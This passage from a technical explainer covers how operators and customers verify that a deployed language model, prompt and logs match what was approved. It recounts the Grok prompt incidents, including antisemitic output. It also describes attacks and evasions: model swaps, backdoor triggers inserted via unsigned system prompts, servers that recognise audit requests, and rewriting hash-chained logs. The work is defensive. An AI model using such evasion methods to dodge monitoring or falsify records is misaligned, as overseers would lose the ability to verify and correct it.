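- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.
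- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

The company did not name the person or explain how the change got past review. Grok's replies blamed a rogue employee, but they are not evidence of who did it, because a chatbot can repeat such a phrase from the posts it reads.

The time in the statement suggests that xAI had some record of the edit, but it is ambiguous by an hour because xAI gave it in Pacific Standard Time, and California was on daylight time in May. The change took place at 11:15 UTC if the label is right, or at 10:15 UTC if xAI meant local time. Anyone comparing the statement with server logs would have to check both times.

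In the third incident, in July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said this was an error. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a code update on the evening of 7 July had added outdated instructions to the bot's input. The instructions stayed in use for 16 hours.

By then xAI was publishing its prompts, but the published history lacked the main line that the company blamed, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison noticed the gap and pointed out that xAI updated the public copy by hand. In a post from before the company's explanation, collected in *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, that copy had misled him into guessing that two other lines were responsible.

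None of the three incidents proves that anyone tampered with a record. The February edit was in plain view. Whoever bypassed the review in May may have wanted to hide the change or only to avoid a delay, and xAI has not released the logs that could settle which. Neglect of the public copy explains the line missing in July at least as well as an attempt to conceal something does. xAI supplied the accounts of all three causes.

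Publishing prompts can help outsiders notice an unauthorised edit, but only if the published prompts match those in use. Willison suggested that xAI update the public copy automatically with each deployment. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that works on AI risk, found that xAI and Anthropic published prompts, while six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published none for their leading systems. Anthropic's published prompts covered its apps but not its API, and they left out the tool descriptions.

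In April 2026, however, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat systems. xAI's GitHub page lists a public collection of Grok prompts, which seems to contradict him unless the collection was out of date by then. The listing alone doesn't show whether it was.

Asking a chatbot for its prompt is no more reliable. One user got what looked like the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok, but Willison noted that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web.

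### How model signing works

A company can protect files against silent replacement by signing them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool for this in April 2025 and a standard format, OpenSSF Model Signing, that June. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. The procedure has four steps:

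1. The signer's software computes a digest of every file that belongs to the model.
2. It lists the files and their digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the signer's private key and stores the signed manifest in a separate file, so the model itself stays unchanged.
4. Before loading the model, the recipient's software checks the signature with the public key, computes the digests again and compares them with the manifest.

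A model with three files and very small digests is enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose someone replaces the weights after signing:

| File | Purpose | Digest in the manifest | Digest before loading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The numbers set by training | 12 | 20 |
| Configuration | The size and structure of the model | 9 | 9 |
| Tokenizer | The rules for splitting text into tokens | 16 | 16 |

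In this example, the manifest's digest is the remainder when the sum of its three numbers is divided by 33. The sum is 37, so the digest is 4. With the small RSA key from earlier, the signature for 4 is 16. The signature passes the recipient's check, so the manifest is genuine. The weights fail the next check because their digest is now 20 instead of 12, and the software does not load the model.

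An attacker could also edit the manifest to list 20 for the weights. All three files would then match the manifest, but the sum would be 45 and the manifest's digest would be 12. The old signature would still give 4, so the signature check would fail. Real software uses a hash function such as SHA-256 for this step because an attacker could easily keep a sum the same by raising one number and lowering another.

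The attacker's remaining option is to sign the edited manifest with a different private key. That signature will verify if the recipient checks it with the attacker's public key, so the recipient has to decide beforehand whose signature to accept. NVIDIA signs all the models in its catalogue in this format and provides a certificate with its public key, so that recipients can check that a signature is NVIDIA's.

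*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking a model's signature every time someone uses the model, including when they upload it to a hub, choose it for deployment or use it as the starting point for another model.

A valid signature shows that the files match a manifest signed with the right key. To conclude that the approved model is running, a company must also know that nobody misused the key, that the version is current, that the signature covers the prompt and settings, and that nothing changed after loading.

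### Stolen keys and approval by two people

Anyone with the signing key can sign any model, whether they are the employee who holds it or an intruder who stole it. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate one with it. They regard digests and signatures as the most promising defence. They also want more than one person to authorise each deployment, and someone independent to verify that the deployed model matches an authorised copy. The log should record who approved the deployment, what tests took place and how the model is supposed to behave.

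The company can enforce this by requiring two people to sign the same manifest. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of stealing any one approver's key in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing both that year is 0.01%. But if both approvers keep their keys on laptops managed by the same administrator, an intruder who takes over the administrator's account may get both keys at once, and the second signature adds little protection.

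In the May incident at xAI, someone was able to change the prompt without going through the company's review process, which shows why the servers themselves should enforce approval. A server that refuses to load anything without two valid signatures is harder to bypass, though an administrator who can reconfigure the server can still remove the rule. Executives can also pressure both approvers, so it helps if one of them reports to someone other than those executives.

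Requiring two signatures also doesn't help if both approvers make the same honest mistake, for example because they relied on the same false test report. A public log of signatures would let the real key holders discover signatures they never made.

### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose the company replaced version 6 because users had found a way around its filters. Version 6 still has a valid signature. An intruder who moves the alias back to it would restore that weakness, and every file would pass the check.

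The signed file that Maruseac and colleagues describe consists of the list of digests, optional annotations and the signature, with no expiry date. A company can put an expiry date in a separate signed approval and have its servers refuse a version whose approval has expired.

The length of the approval period is a compromise. If approvals last 30 days, an intruder could restore version 6 up to 30 days after its last approval. Weekly approvals reduce this to seven days, but two approvers would have to sign 104 times a year between them for each version in use, and they may stop reading a statement they sign every week. If both are on holiday when an approval expires, the service stops or someone has to override the check. The server also needs a clock that the intruder can't set back.

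Refusing any version with a lower number than the current one would stop the intruder sooner. But engineers sometimes have a good reason to go back to an earlier version, for instance when version 7 gives wrong answers. They could then issue a new approval for version 6, which would leave a record of who decided to go back.

### Prompts and settings outside the signature

The signature protects only the files in the manifest. Maruseac and colleagues' format lets the signer choose what to include, such as configuration files and other material. If the example company signs only the weights, configuration and tokenizer, someone can delete a safety instruction from the system prompt without invalidating the signature.

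*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is a more ambitious proposal with the same gap. This single-author draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes signed records for every stage from the training data to each answer. The deployment record includes the model's ID, a digest of its weights, the key that will sign its answers and a statement about the hardware, but it has no field for the system prompt or the filters. If Grok had used this scheme in May 2025, the altered prompt would not have invalidated any of the signatures.

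Banerjee and Aarne mention a way to exploit such a gap. Attackers can train a model to behave normally until it reads a secret trigger phrase. If the developer unknowingly approves such a model, its weights match the approved digest, and an attacker who can edit the system prompt only has to insert the trigger.

A company can remedy this by signing the whole configuration, including the weights, any adapter, the system prompt, the filters, and settings such as temperature. Some prompt text changes for legitimate reasons. Willison found in August 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 received the current date through a hidden prompt when used through the API, so a digest of that prompt would have changed every day. A company can instead sign a template with a blank for the date and log each date that it inserts.

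Even a signed template may differ from the instructions the model receives. In the July incident at xAI, other code added instructions to the bot's prompt, so a check on the stored prompt file would probably have passed. To catch such an addition, the serving software has to compute a digest of the fully assembled instructions just before the model receives them, or the company has to also sign the code that assembles them.

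### Changes after loading

A signature check only shows that the files were genuine when they were checked. Someone with control of the server could load approved files and then replace the weights in memory. The check may also be done on a different copy from the one being served. NVIDIA's instructions have the customer download a second copy of the model and verify that, although its software separately checks the files it downloads for use. Verifying the second copy shows that the catalogue contains genuine files, but the customer needs other evidence that the server loaded the same ones.

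Banerjee and Aarne propose comparing the served model with reference digests at regular intervals. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 GB, so computing its digest at one gigabyte a second would take a little over two minutes, which makes an hourly check practical. The proposal is much harder to apply to a model in training, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed digest to compare them with.

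An intruder who knows the schedule can restore the original weights shortly before each check. Random checks make this harder. For models too large to hash in one piece, Sharif suggests a separate digest for each layer, or stage of computation. A server could then check one randomly chosen layer every minute. If someone has altered one layer out of 80, the chance that all 240 checks in four hours miss it is (79/80)²⁴⁰, or about 5%.

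The weights in memory may also differ from the file for legitimate reasons. Serving software often splits a model across several GPUs or rounds its weights to save space, so the company needs reference digests for the loaded form. For rounded models, Sharif proposes a signed record that links the digests of the original and rounded versions and lists the rounding error in each layer. An unusually large error in a few layers could indicate tampering.

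These checks are only as trustworthy as the program that runs them. An intruder who controls the server can make the program return the approved digest no matter what is in memory. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore prefer a channel that the hardware enforces.

### Signing every answer

Sharif's proposal extends signatures to individual answers. For request r-81c4, the server would sign digests of the prompt, the answer and the model's weights, along with the model's version, the time and a sequence number. Each earlier record in the chain contains a digest of the one before it, so an auditor could trace the answer back to the deployment, the approved weights and the training data.

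The serving software fills in the digest of the weights, so it could fill in a false one. Sharif's list of threats includes a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model to save money. That provider holds the signing key, so it could attach the better model's digest to the cheaper model's answers and sign them. The hardware statement in the deployment record would have to rule this out.

Old answers may also become hard to check. Sharif recommends that providers replace the keys that sign answers at least monthly, and move each old public key from their public list to an archive after a further 30 days. An investigator examining a year-old answer would then have to get the key from the provider under investigation, unless someone else had saved a copy.

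The draft expired on 2 October 2026, and publication as a draft does not mean the IETF endorses it. Customers who receive no signatures and can't inspect the provider's files can still compare the answers they get with those they would expect from the approved model.

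## Testing a served model by its answers

A customer who can't inspect a provider's files can test the model through its answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the served model and to a trusted copy of the claimed model, then looks for differences. The trusted copy may be an open model's published weights running on the tester's machine, or the model served by its original developer. The tester can also compare new answers with ones collected from the served model before any suspicion arose. An operator that doubts its version records can run the same tests on its own deployment.

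Some models differ so much that repeating one prompt is enough to tell them apart. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100. In 30 tries, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. If a service sold as Claude Sonnet 5 answered 42 in all 30 tries, its customers would have good reason to doubt the label. Version 6 and version 7 of the support assistant would probably differ much less, so telling them apart would take statistical analysis.

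### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test to check whether a served model matches a trusted copy. P is the set of probabilities that the trusted copy assigns to every possible answer to each prompt, and Q is the same for the served model. The tester sees only answers sampled from P and Q. The tester assumes that P = Q and rejects this assumption if the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain. The test's false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging an unchanged model, and its power is the probability of flagging a changed one.

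Their test lines up two answers and counts the positions where the tokens match. It averages this count over pairs of answers within each set and over pairs with one answer from each set, and then computes:

average within P + average within Q − 2 × average between P and Q

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the served model, but an answer from the trusted copy matches one from the served model in only 10 on average. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If the same model had written both sets of answers, the result would be close to zero.

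The test had a median power of 77.4% against models with rounded weights or hidden watermarks, using 25 prompts with ten answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test can't show why an endpoint differs, since a provider may have swapped the model, rounded its weights to save memory, or made a mistake in the settings.

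### Why an honest server gives different answers to the same request

A tester cannot simply compare one answer with another, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently. At any temperature above zero, the server picks tokens partly by chance. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely token, but the answers can still vary because of rounding.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on how many requests it is processing together, and therefore on other customers' traffic. It also varies between types of GPU and between serving programs.

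These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and all later tokens depend on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen3 model received the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. A single mismatch is therefore not evidence of tampering.

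### Log probability tracking

Along with each token, some services return the most likely candidates and their log probabilities, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them. If a token's probability falls from 50% to 45%, its log probability falls from −0.69 to −0.80, and a few requests may reveal the change. Someone who sees only the chosen tokens would need more than 1,500 answers from each model for an 80% chance of noticing, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

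Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use this to detect changes over time. Their program sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and saves the list of log probabilities. It repeats this N times in each of two periods. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the program gives it the lowest value on that list, because its true value can't be higher. It then averages each token's log probability over each period and computes:

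S = average over all tokens of |mean in period 1 − mean in period 2|

The program uses a permutation test to judge whether S is too large to be due to chance. It mixes the samples from both periods, splits them at random into two new groups of N, and computes S again. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of random splits that gave an S at least as large as the original.

Suppose a token's log probability was −0.50, −0.51 and −0.52 in the first period and −0.80, −0.81 and −0.82 in the second, so S is 0.30. There are 20 ways to assign the six values to the two periods, three to each. Only the real assignment and the one with the periods swapped give 0.30, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%, which is weak evidence despite the clear gap. With ten samples per period and the same clean separation, the p-value would be 2/184,756, or about 0.001%.

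For a benchmark, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them a little further, deleting weights or adding noise. They measured each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost of sampling once an hour for a year |
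| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the benchmark doesn't firmly establish that log probability tracking is more accurate than the algebra questions. But log probability tracking is cheap enough to make constant monitoring practical.

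Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers, sending each one a request every hour for more than four months. Hourly tests with an ordinary 5% false-alarm threshold would produce about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint, so they used a stricter one. They compared each 24-hour window with the next and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

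The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without the providers' records, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 37 were new models and how many were software updates. One change was probably superficial, because the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

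### Tests that need only one word of text

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that works without them. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, rounding makes an unchanged model keep switching between the two. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

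Their program finds such prompts by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those whose answers differ. It found at least one for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. On a benchmark of small changes, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year per endpoint, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier text-only method at the same price.

These near-ties show that a model has changed, but not which model replaced it. Bruckner's fingerprints are better suited to identifying the new one. He gave 165 models ten tasks, such as naming a random colour or city, in four languages. A model's fingerprint is the set of its answer frequencies for all 40 combinations of task and language. The distance between two fingerprints ranges from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no answers in common. The typical distance was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between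 different models.

The full test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors when the acceptance limit was set to make the two error rates equal. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word requests, the rate was 10.6%. The results were worse when the reference answers came from a different provider of the same model. These error rates are too high to support an accusation. If one endpoint in 100 served the wrong model, the full test would wrongly flag about seven endpoints for each one that did. Fingerprinting takes few resources, so it is useful for choosing which endpoints to investigate further.

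### API-TAIL

A provider that replaces the model for only some requests is harder to catch, because most answers are genuine. Honest providers also differ in their temperatures, default system prompts, and penalties for repeated words. Comparing every provider with one standard setup will wrongly flag some of them, but a test loose enough to allow for all these differences may miss a real swap.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address this by looking for individual answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. The tester needs a copy of the claimed model's weights but only text from the provider. For each answer, the program runs the claimed model over the text and finds the probability it would have given each token. The surprisal s of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so unlikely tokens have high values. The claimed model's probabilities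 also give the surprisal's expected value H and variance σ² at each position. The score of an answer is:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

The sums run over all tokens in the answer. Suppose the claimed model always had two possible next tokens, one with a probability of 90% and the other 10%. In an answer of 30 tokens, it would choose the unlikely token three times on average. If an answer contained eight unlikely tokens, its score would be (8 − 3) / √(30 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 3.04. This means the answer is about three standard deviations more surprising than expected from the claimed model.

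An honest provider that uses a higher temperature will produce more unlikely tokens in all its answers. The program therefore tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and chooses the one at which the scores of all the answers add up to nearly zero. This mostly cancels any shift that affects the whole batch. If a different model wrote 20 of 200 answers, no single temperature will fit both groups, and many of the 20 will keep high scores. The program counts the answers with a score above 3.

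To set the test's threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model themselves in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they simulated 2,000 honest audits and found the count that only 5% of the audits exceeded. The threshold is the highest of these counts. If three configurations gave counts of 3, 5 and 7, the test would flag a provider only at 8 or more.

They checked the false-alarm rate on 26 honest endpoints, repeating the audit 4,000 times on each with different samples of real answers. For the power figures below, a similar but cheaper or older model answered 10% of 200 requests.

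| Claimed model and type of request | Highest false-alarm rate at an honest endpoint | Power at 10% substitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 30 tokens | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 400 tokens | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-31B, up to 30 tokens | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B, up to 400 tokens | 6.9% | 100% |

A test that never flags anything will also have a low false-alarm rate. When adapted to the same range of configurations, model equality testing had no power to detect 10% substitution on the short answers. The choice of configurations also affects false alarms. When Mei and colleagues left out the repetition penalties, the test falsely flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits.

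API-TAIL can also fail to detect a model's previous release. The Qwen substitute in the table was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, served by an outside provider. When the same older model ran on its developer's platform, the test had zero power at 10% substitution with long answers. Doubling the sample to 400 requests did not help, and at 25% substitution the power was 7%. With short answers from that platform, it was 42%. This is discouraging for the support assistant, because an intruder who moves the alias back to version 6 also replaces a model with its close predecessor.

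System prompts cause trouble for text-based tests. One provider in the study openly added its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that such prompts cause text-based tests to flag honest providers, and proposes comparing which software tools a model calls instead of comparing its text. An operator testing its own deployment can benefit from the same sensitivity by giving the approved prompt to the trusted copy. Any remaining difference might then reveal an unauthorised edit like those to Grok's prompt.

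### Replaying logged requests

The tests above send new requests, so they examine only the model that is running now. An investigator may also want to know which model answered request r-81c4 on 3 March. If the log contains the full prompt and answer, the investigator can run the request again on a trusted copy and compare the two answers.

Karvonen and colleagues make this comparison precise by also recording the seed, the starting number from which the server generates its random choices. Widely used serving software picks a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. Suppose "refund" scores 2.0 and "credit" scores 1.5, and the seed produces noise of 0.1 for "refund" and 0.9 for "credit". The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the server picks "credit". A checker with the same seed adds the same noise. Rounding may change its totals to 2.11 and 2.39, but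 "credit" is still higher. If the log contains "refund" instead, the checker records the 0.28 gap between its two totals.

In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the server was honest. The average gap over 300 tokens was enough to detect a model whose weights were rounded to four bits, with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to several thousand tokens. The checker is faster than the original server because it processes a finished answer all at once instead of producing it token by token.

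Replaying requests should also expose many rewritten answers, though Karvonen and colleagues did not test edited logs. If someone replaced a harmful sentence in a logged answer, the model and seed would probably not reproduce the new words. A fabricated entry is harder to catch. Anyone with access to the approved model can run it on an invented prompt and log the genuine result, which will pass the check even though no customer sent the request. Replaying the log also can't reveal deleted entries.

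To use this method, an investigator needs the complete input, including the system prompt and any documents the model read, as well as the answer, settings, seed and original weights. The sample log entry for r-81c4 has a temperature of 0.2 but no seed, and its text may be missing. At temperature zero the seed makes no difference, so a customer can check an open model without the provider's help. Karvonen and colleagues did this with five providers of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Two of the three that diverged most, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much of the difference.

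A related method compares the model's internal states, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. The server saves a compressed form of them with the answer, and the checker recomputes them. The checker can then recognise four-bit rounding from just two tokens. However, matching states show only that the approved model can process the text, not that it wrote it. A dishonest server could get an answer from anywhere, then run the approved model over it and save the resulting states. Karvonen and colleagues say that matching states prove "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity".

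One reply is that a provider who cheats in this way still has to run the expensive model, so it saves nothing. This deterrent is much weaker against an intruder on someone else's servers, who doesn't pay for the computing time. Checking the tokens against a seed is stronger, provided the intruder can't choose the seed after seeing the answer.

The checker must also be out of the intruder's reach. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who controls the server that answers requests, and they put the replay on a separate, isolated machine.

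### How rare a swap can be and still be found

Suppose one in 10,000 of the support assistant's requests, or 432 a day, goes to a swapped model. If those requests are chosen at random, 200 test requests have a chance of 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%, of reaching the swapped model at least once. The other 98% of the time, all 200 answers come from the approved model, and no analysis of them can reveal the swap.

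Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, give a formula for the number of requests needed. Their test asks for random digits or strings and looks for "tells", answers that would be unusual for the claimed model. If the swapped model answers a fraction ε of requests and produces a tell with probability q, the number of requests that leaves a chance δ of seeing none is:

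m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

For ε = 0.0001 and a 5% chance of missing the swap, m is about 30,000 if every answer from the substituted model reveals the swap, and about 60,000 if only half do.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the approved model almost never produces a tell. If it produced one in every 1,000 answers, 30,000 requests would yield about 30 tells from the approved model and three from the swapped model. The approved model's count varies by five or six between samples, so three more tells would go unnoticed. To detect the excess with 95% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the tester would need about 1.1 million requests, a quarter of the assistant's daily traffic.

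Zhang and colleagues' experiments with commercial models used much larger fractions. When the models were clearly different, their test needed roughly 8 requests to detect a 40% substitution and 64 to detect 5%, so halving the fraction doubled the number of requests needed. When models are hard to tell apart, halving the fraction quadruples that number.

All these figures assume that the server chooses requests at random. If an intruder swaps the model for only one customer's account, every test from that account will reach the swapped model, but no number of tests from other accounts will. An operator that suspects a particular account was targeted can start by replaying its logged requests.

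### Servers that recognise test requests

A server may treat tests differently from ordinary traffic. Some tests are easy to recognise, such as a request for one token in reply to the letter "x" or a prompt copied from a published audit. If the server sends these requests to the approved model and all others to a different model, it will pass these tests. Bruckner distinguishes providers that don't look for tests, those that recognise known test prompts, and those that imitate the claimed model's answers to any prompt.

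*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses natural requests and sends each only once so that its test isn't recognized. API-TAIL also sends each prompt once, and draws its prompts from real conversations, code and mathematics. Bruckner suggests rewording his questions for each audit, but he has not yet tested whether rewording changes a model's fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that developers can train a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint, so a matching fingerprint doesn't prove a model's identity.

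Checks at temperature zero have a similar weakness, since a server could use the approved model only for requests at that temperature. An operator can make its tests harder to single out by drawing them from past customer requests, with personal data removed, and sending them through its applications at their usual settings.

A server could also store earlier answers and repeat them when the same test arrives. Bruckner looked for this by checking whether identical answers came back unusually fast, and found no sign of it. He did find that 13.4% of requests used stored computations for the prompt, which is harmless because the server still generates a fresh answer.

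### Changes that appear only on a trigger

A model with a secret trigger phrase answers ordinary test prompts normally, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to see the bad behaviour. Some tests can still detect that someone has altered the model, because training it to respond to the phrase usually shifts its other answers slightly.

Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on computer code and then tested it by having it continue Wikipedia articles. Although the test didn't involve code, it detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the training data. Log probability tracking can detect changes as small as a single training step. It was much less sensitive to training with adapters, which changes the model far less. In one small model, a single step of adapter training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary training.

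These tests work only if the tester has a reference from before the change. If the approved version already had the trigger, the served model's answers will match the reference. They will also match if an intruder leaves the weights alone but changes the serving code to send requests containing the phrase to another model. Replaying a logged request that contained the phrase could expose the altered code, since the trusted copy would give a different answer, but not a trigger in the approved weights, since the trusted copy would have it too.

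### Using these tests against a hidden intruder

Most of these methods are designed to catch a provider that replaces the model to save money. Such a provider has to do this for a substantial share of requests, and usually keeps doing it. An intruder may need to replace the model for only a few requests or a single night. The tests are therefore more useful against lasting changes, such as replaced files in the folder for version 7, than against brief or selective ones.

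Suppose someone points the "production" alias at version 5 for eight hours and then moves it back. With one sample an hour, altered answers would make up at most eight of the 24 samples in Chauvin and colleagues' window, so S would reach only about a third of its full value. That full value would have to be at least 3.0 for S to pass their limit of 1.0. The later study with near-tied prompts took three samples a day and counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so it would not have counted this one.

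The example company can do better on its own servers by sampling answers every few minutes and comparing them with a reference from the day it approved version 7. It knows the right prompt and settings, so it doesn't have to allow for the whole range that API-TAIL tolerates. It can also record seeds and keep the approved weights for replays.

When a test raises an alarm, the company still has to find the cause. A new GPU type or a software update can change the answers as much as an intruder can, but the control-plane log or the maintenance records should show that kind of change. If the answers changed at 02:00 and nobody recorded a change near that time, the company should investigate.

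Outsiders can sometimes make the same comparison with public information. In early 2026, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days with near-tied prompts and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a company that rents out open models. The entry recorded that on 29 January the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion weights.

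## Logs in which later changes show

Replaying request r-81c4 identifies the model that answered it only if the log still holds the prompt and answer that the server recorded on 3 March. An ordinary log doesn't guarantee this, because anyone who can edit the file can change "version 7" to "version 6", and the file will then look as if it had always contained "version 6".

A tamper-resistant log is hard to change, for instance because it is stored on a write-once disc. A tamper-evident log may be as easy to change as any other file, but a reader who checks it can tell if someone has changed it. Cryptography alone provides only tamper evidence. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that no cryptographic method can stop an intruder from deleting entries.

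If an intruder breaks in and deletes a tamper-evident log, the company learns that somebody tampered with it but not which files that person touched, so it has to treat every file on the server as possibly compromised. Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, therefore see deterrence as the main benefit of tamper evidence. An intruder who leaves the log alone may escape notice because nobody reads the entries, whereas a deletion is certain to show up when someone checks the log for tampering.

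### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the software stores each entry with a digest computed from that entry and the previous digest. Each digest therefore depends on the whole log up to that point.

A small calculation can stand in for a real hash function. It multiplies the previous chain value by 10, adds the entry's version number and number of output tokens, and takes the remainder after division by 97. That remainder is the entry's chain value. The chain starts from 0, so for the first request below, 0 + 7 + 140 is 147, which leaves a remainder of 50.

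| Request | Version | Output tokens | Chain value | Chain value if r-81c4 says version 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r-81c2 | 7 | 140 | 50 | 50 |
| r-81c3 | 7 | 95 | 20 | 20 |
| r-81c4 | 7 | 186 | 5 | 4 |
| r-81c5 | 7 | 71 | 31 | 21 |

If an intruder edits only the version number of r-81c4, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 4 where the log has 5. If the intruder also replaces the 5 with a 4, the next entry no longer matches, because its value should now be 21 and the log has 31. Deleting r-81c4 would change the calculated value for r-81c5 to 84.

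With a formula this simple, the intruder could cancel out the edit by raising the token count from 186 to 187, but SHA-256 prevents such offsetting changes.

A more basic weakness of a hash chain is that calculating it needs no secret, so an intruder who can write to the whole file can recompute every value after the edit. The log then ends in 21 and passes every internal check. One computer can easily do this even for a full day of 4.32 million entries.

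Only a copy of the original 31 in a place the intruder can't reach will expose the change. A checkpoint, which is a signed digest of a log's whole content at one moment, is such a copy. The example company could sign the statement "four entries, last value 31" and send it to a separate system. The signature alone wouldn't help if the signing key were on the same server as the log, because the intruder could use it to sign "four entries, last value 21".

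*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a similar feature of AWS CloudTrail, which issues signed digest files that customers can use to check the log files it delivered. The digest files don't cover Bedrock's separate invocation log.

### Replacing the key after every entry

A company can also protect its log entries with a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that software computes from a text and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can make a valid tag for an altered text. But if the server uses the same key all day, an intruder who takes it over in the evening can find the key and make valid tags for altered versions of the morning's entries.

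Forward security solves this problem. The server replaces the key after each entry and destroys the old one, so an intruder finds only the current key. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, who worked on the idea in 1997, with first defining this kind of protection for logs. Schneier and Kelsey's version is the basis of many later systems. For entry number j, with the current key Aⱼ, the server does the following:

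1. It encrypts the entry with a one-time key derived from Aⱼ and the type of entry.
2. It computes the chain digest Yⱼ = hash(Yⱼ₋₁, encrypted entry, type).
3. It computes the tag Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ) and stores it with the entry.
4. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = hash("Increment Hash", Aⱼ), and overwrites Aⱼ.

A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key, A₀. From this it can compute every later key and check every tag.

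Suppose the four requests above are entries 1 to 4 and an intruder takes over the server just after the fourth. The intruder finds A₅ in memory and can compute A₆, A₇ and so on. But the intruder needs A₃ to make a new tag for r-81c4, and would have to reverse the hash function twice to get it from A₅. The intruder can still rewrite the chain digests, which need no key, but the old tags will no longer match them.

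The encryption in the first step also stops the intruder from reading earlier entries, which is useful for a log that contains customers' prompts. The trusted machine can give an auditor the keys for only some types of entry.

This works only if no copy of the old keys survives. A snapshot of the server's memory from noon would contain the noon key, and anyone who found the snapshot could forge the afternoon's entries. Schneier and Kelsey also note that an entry has no protection if the intruder gets in after the server has written it but before the server has replaced the key.

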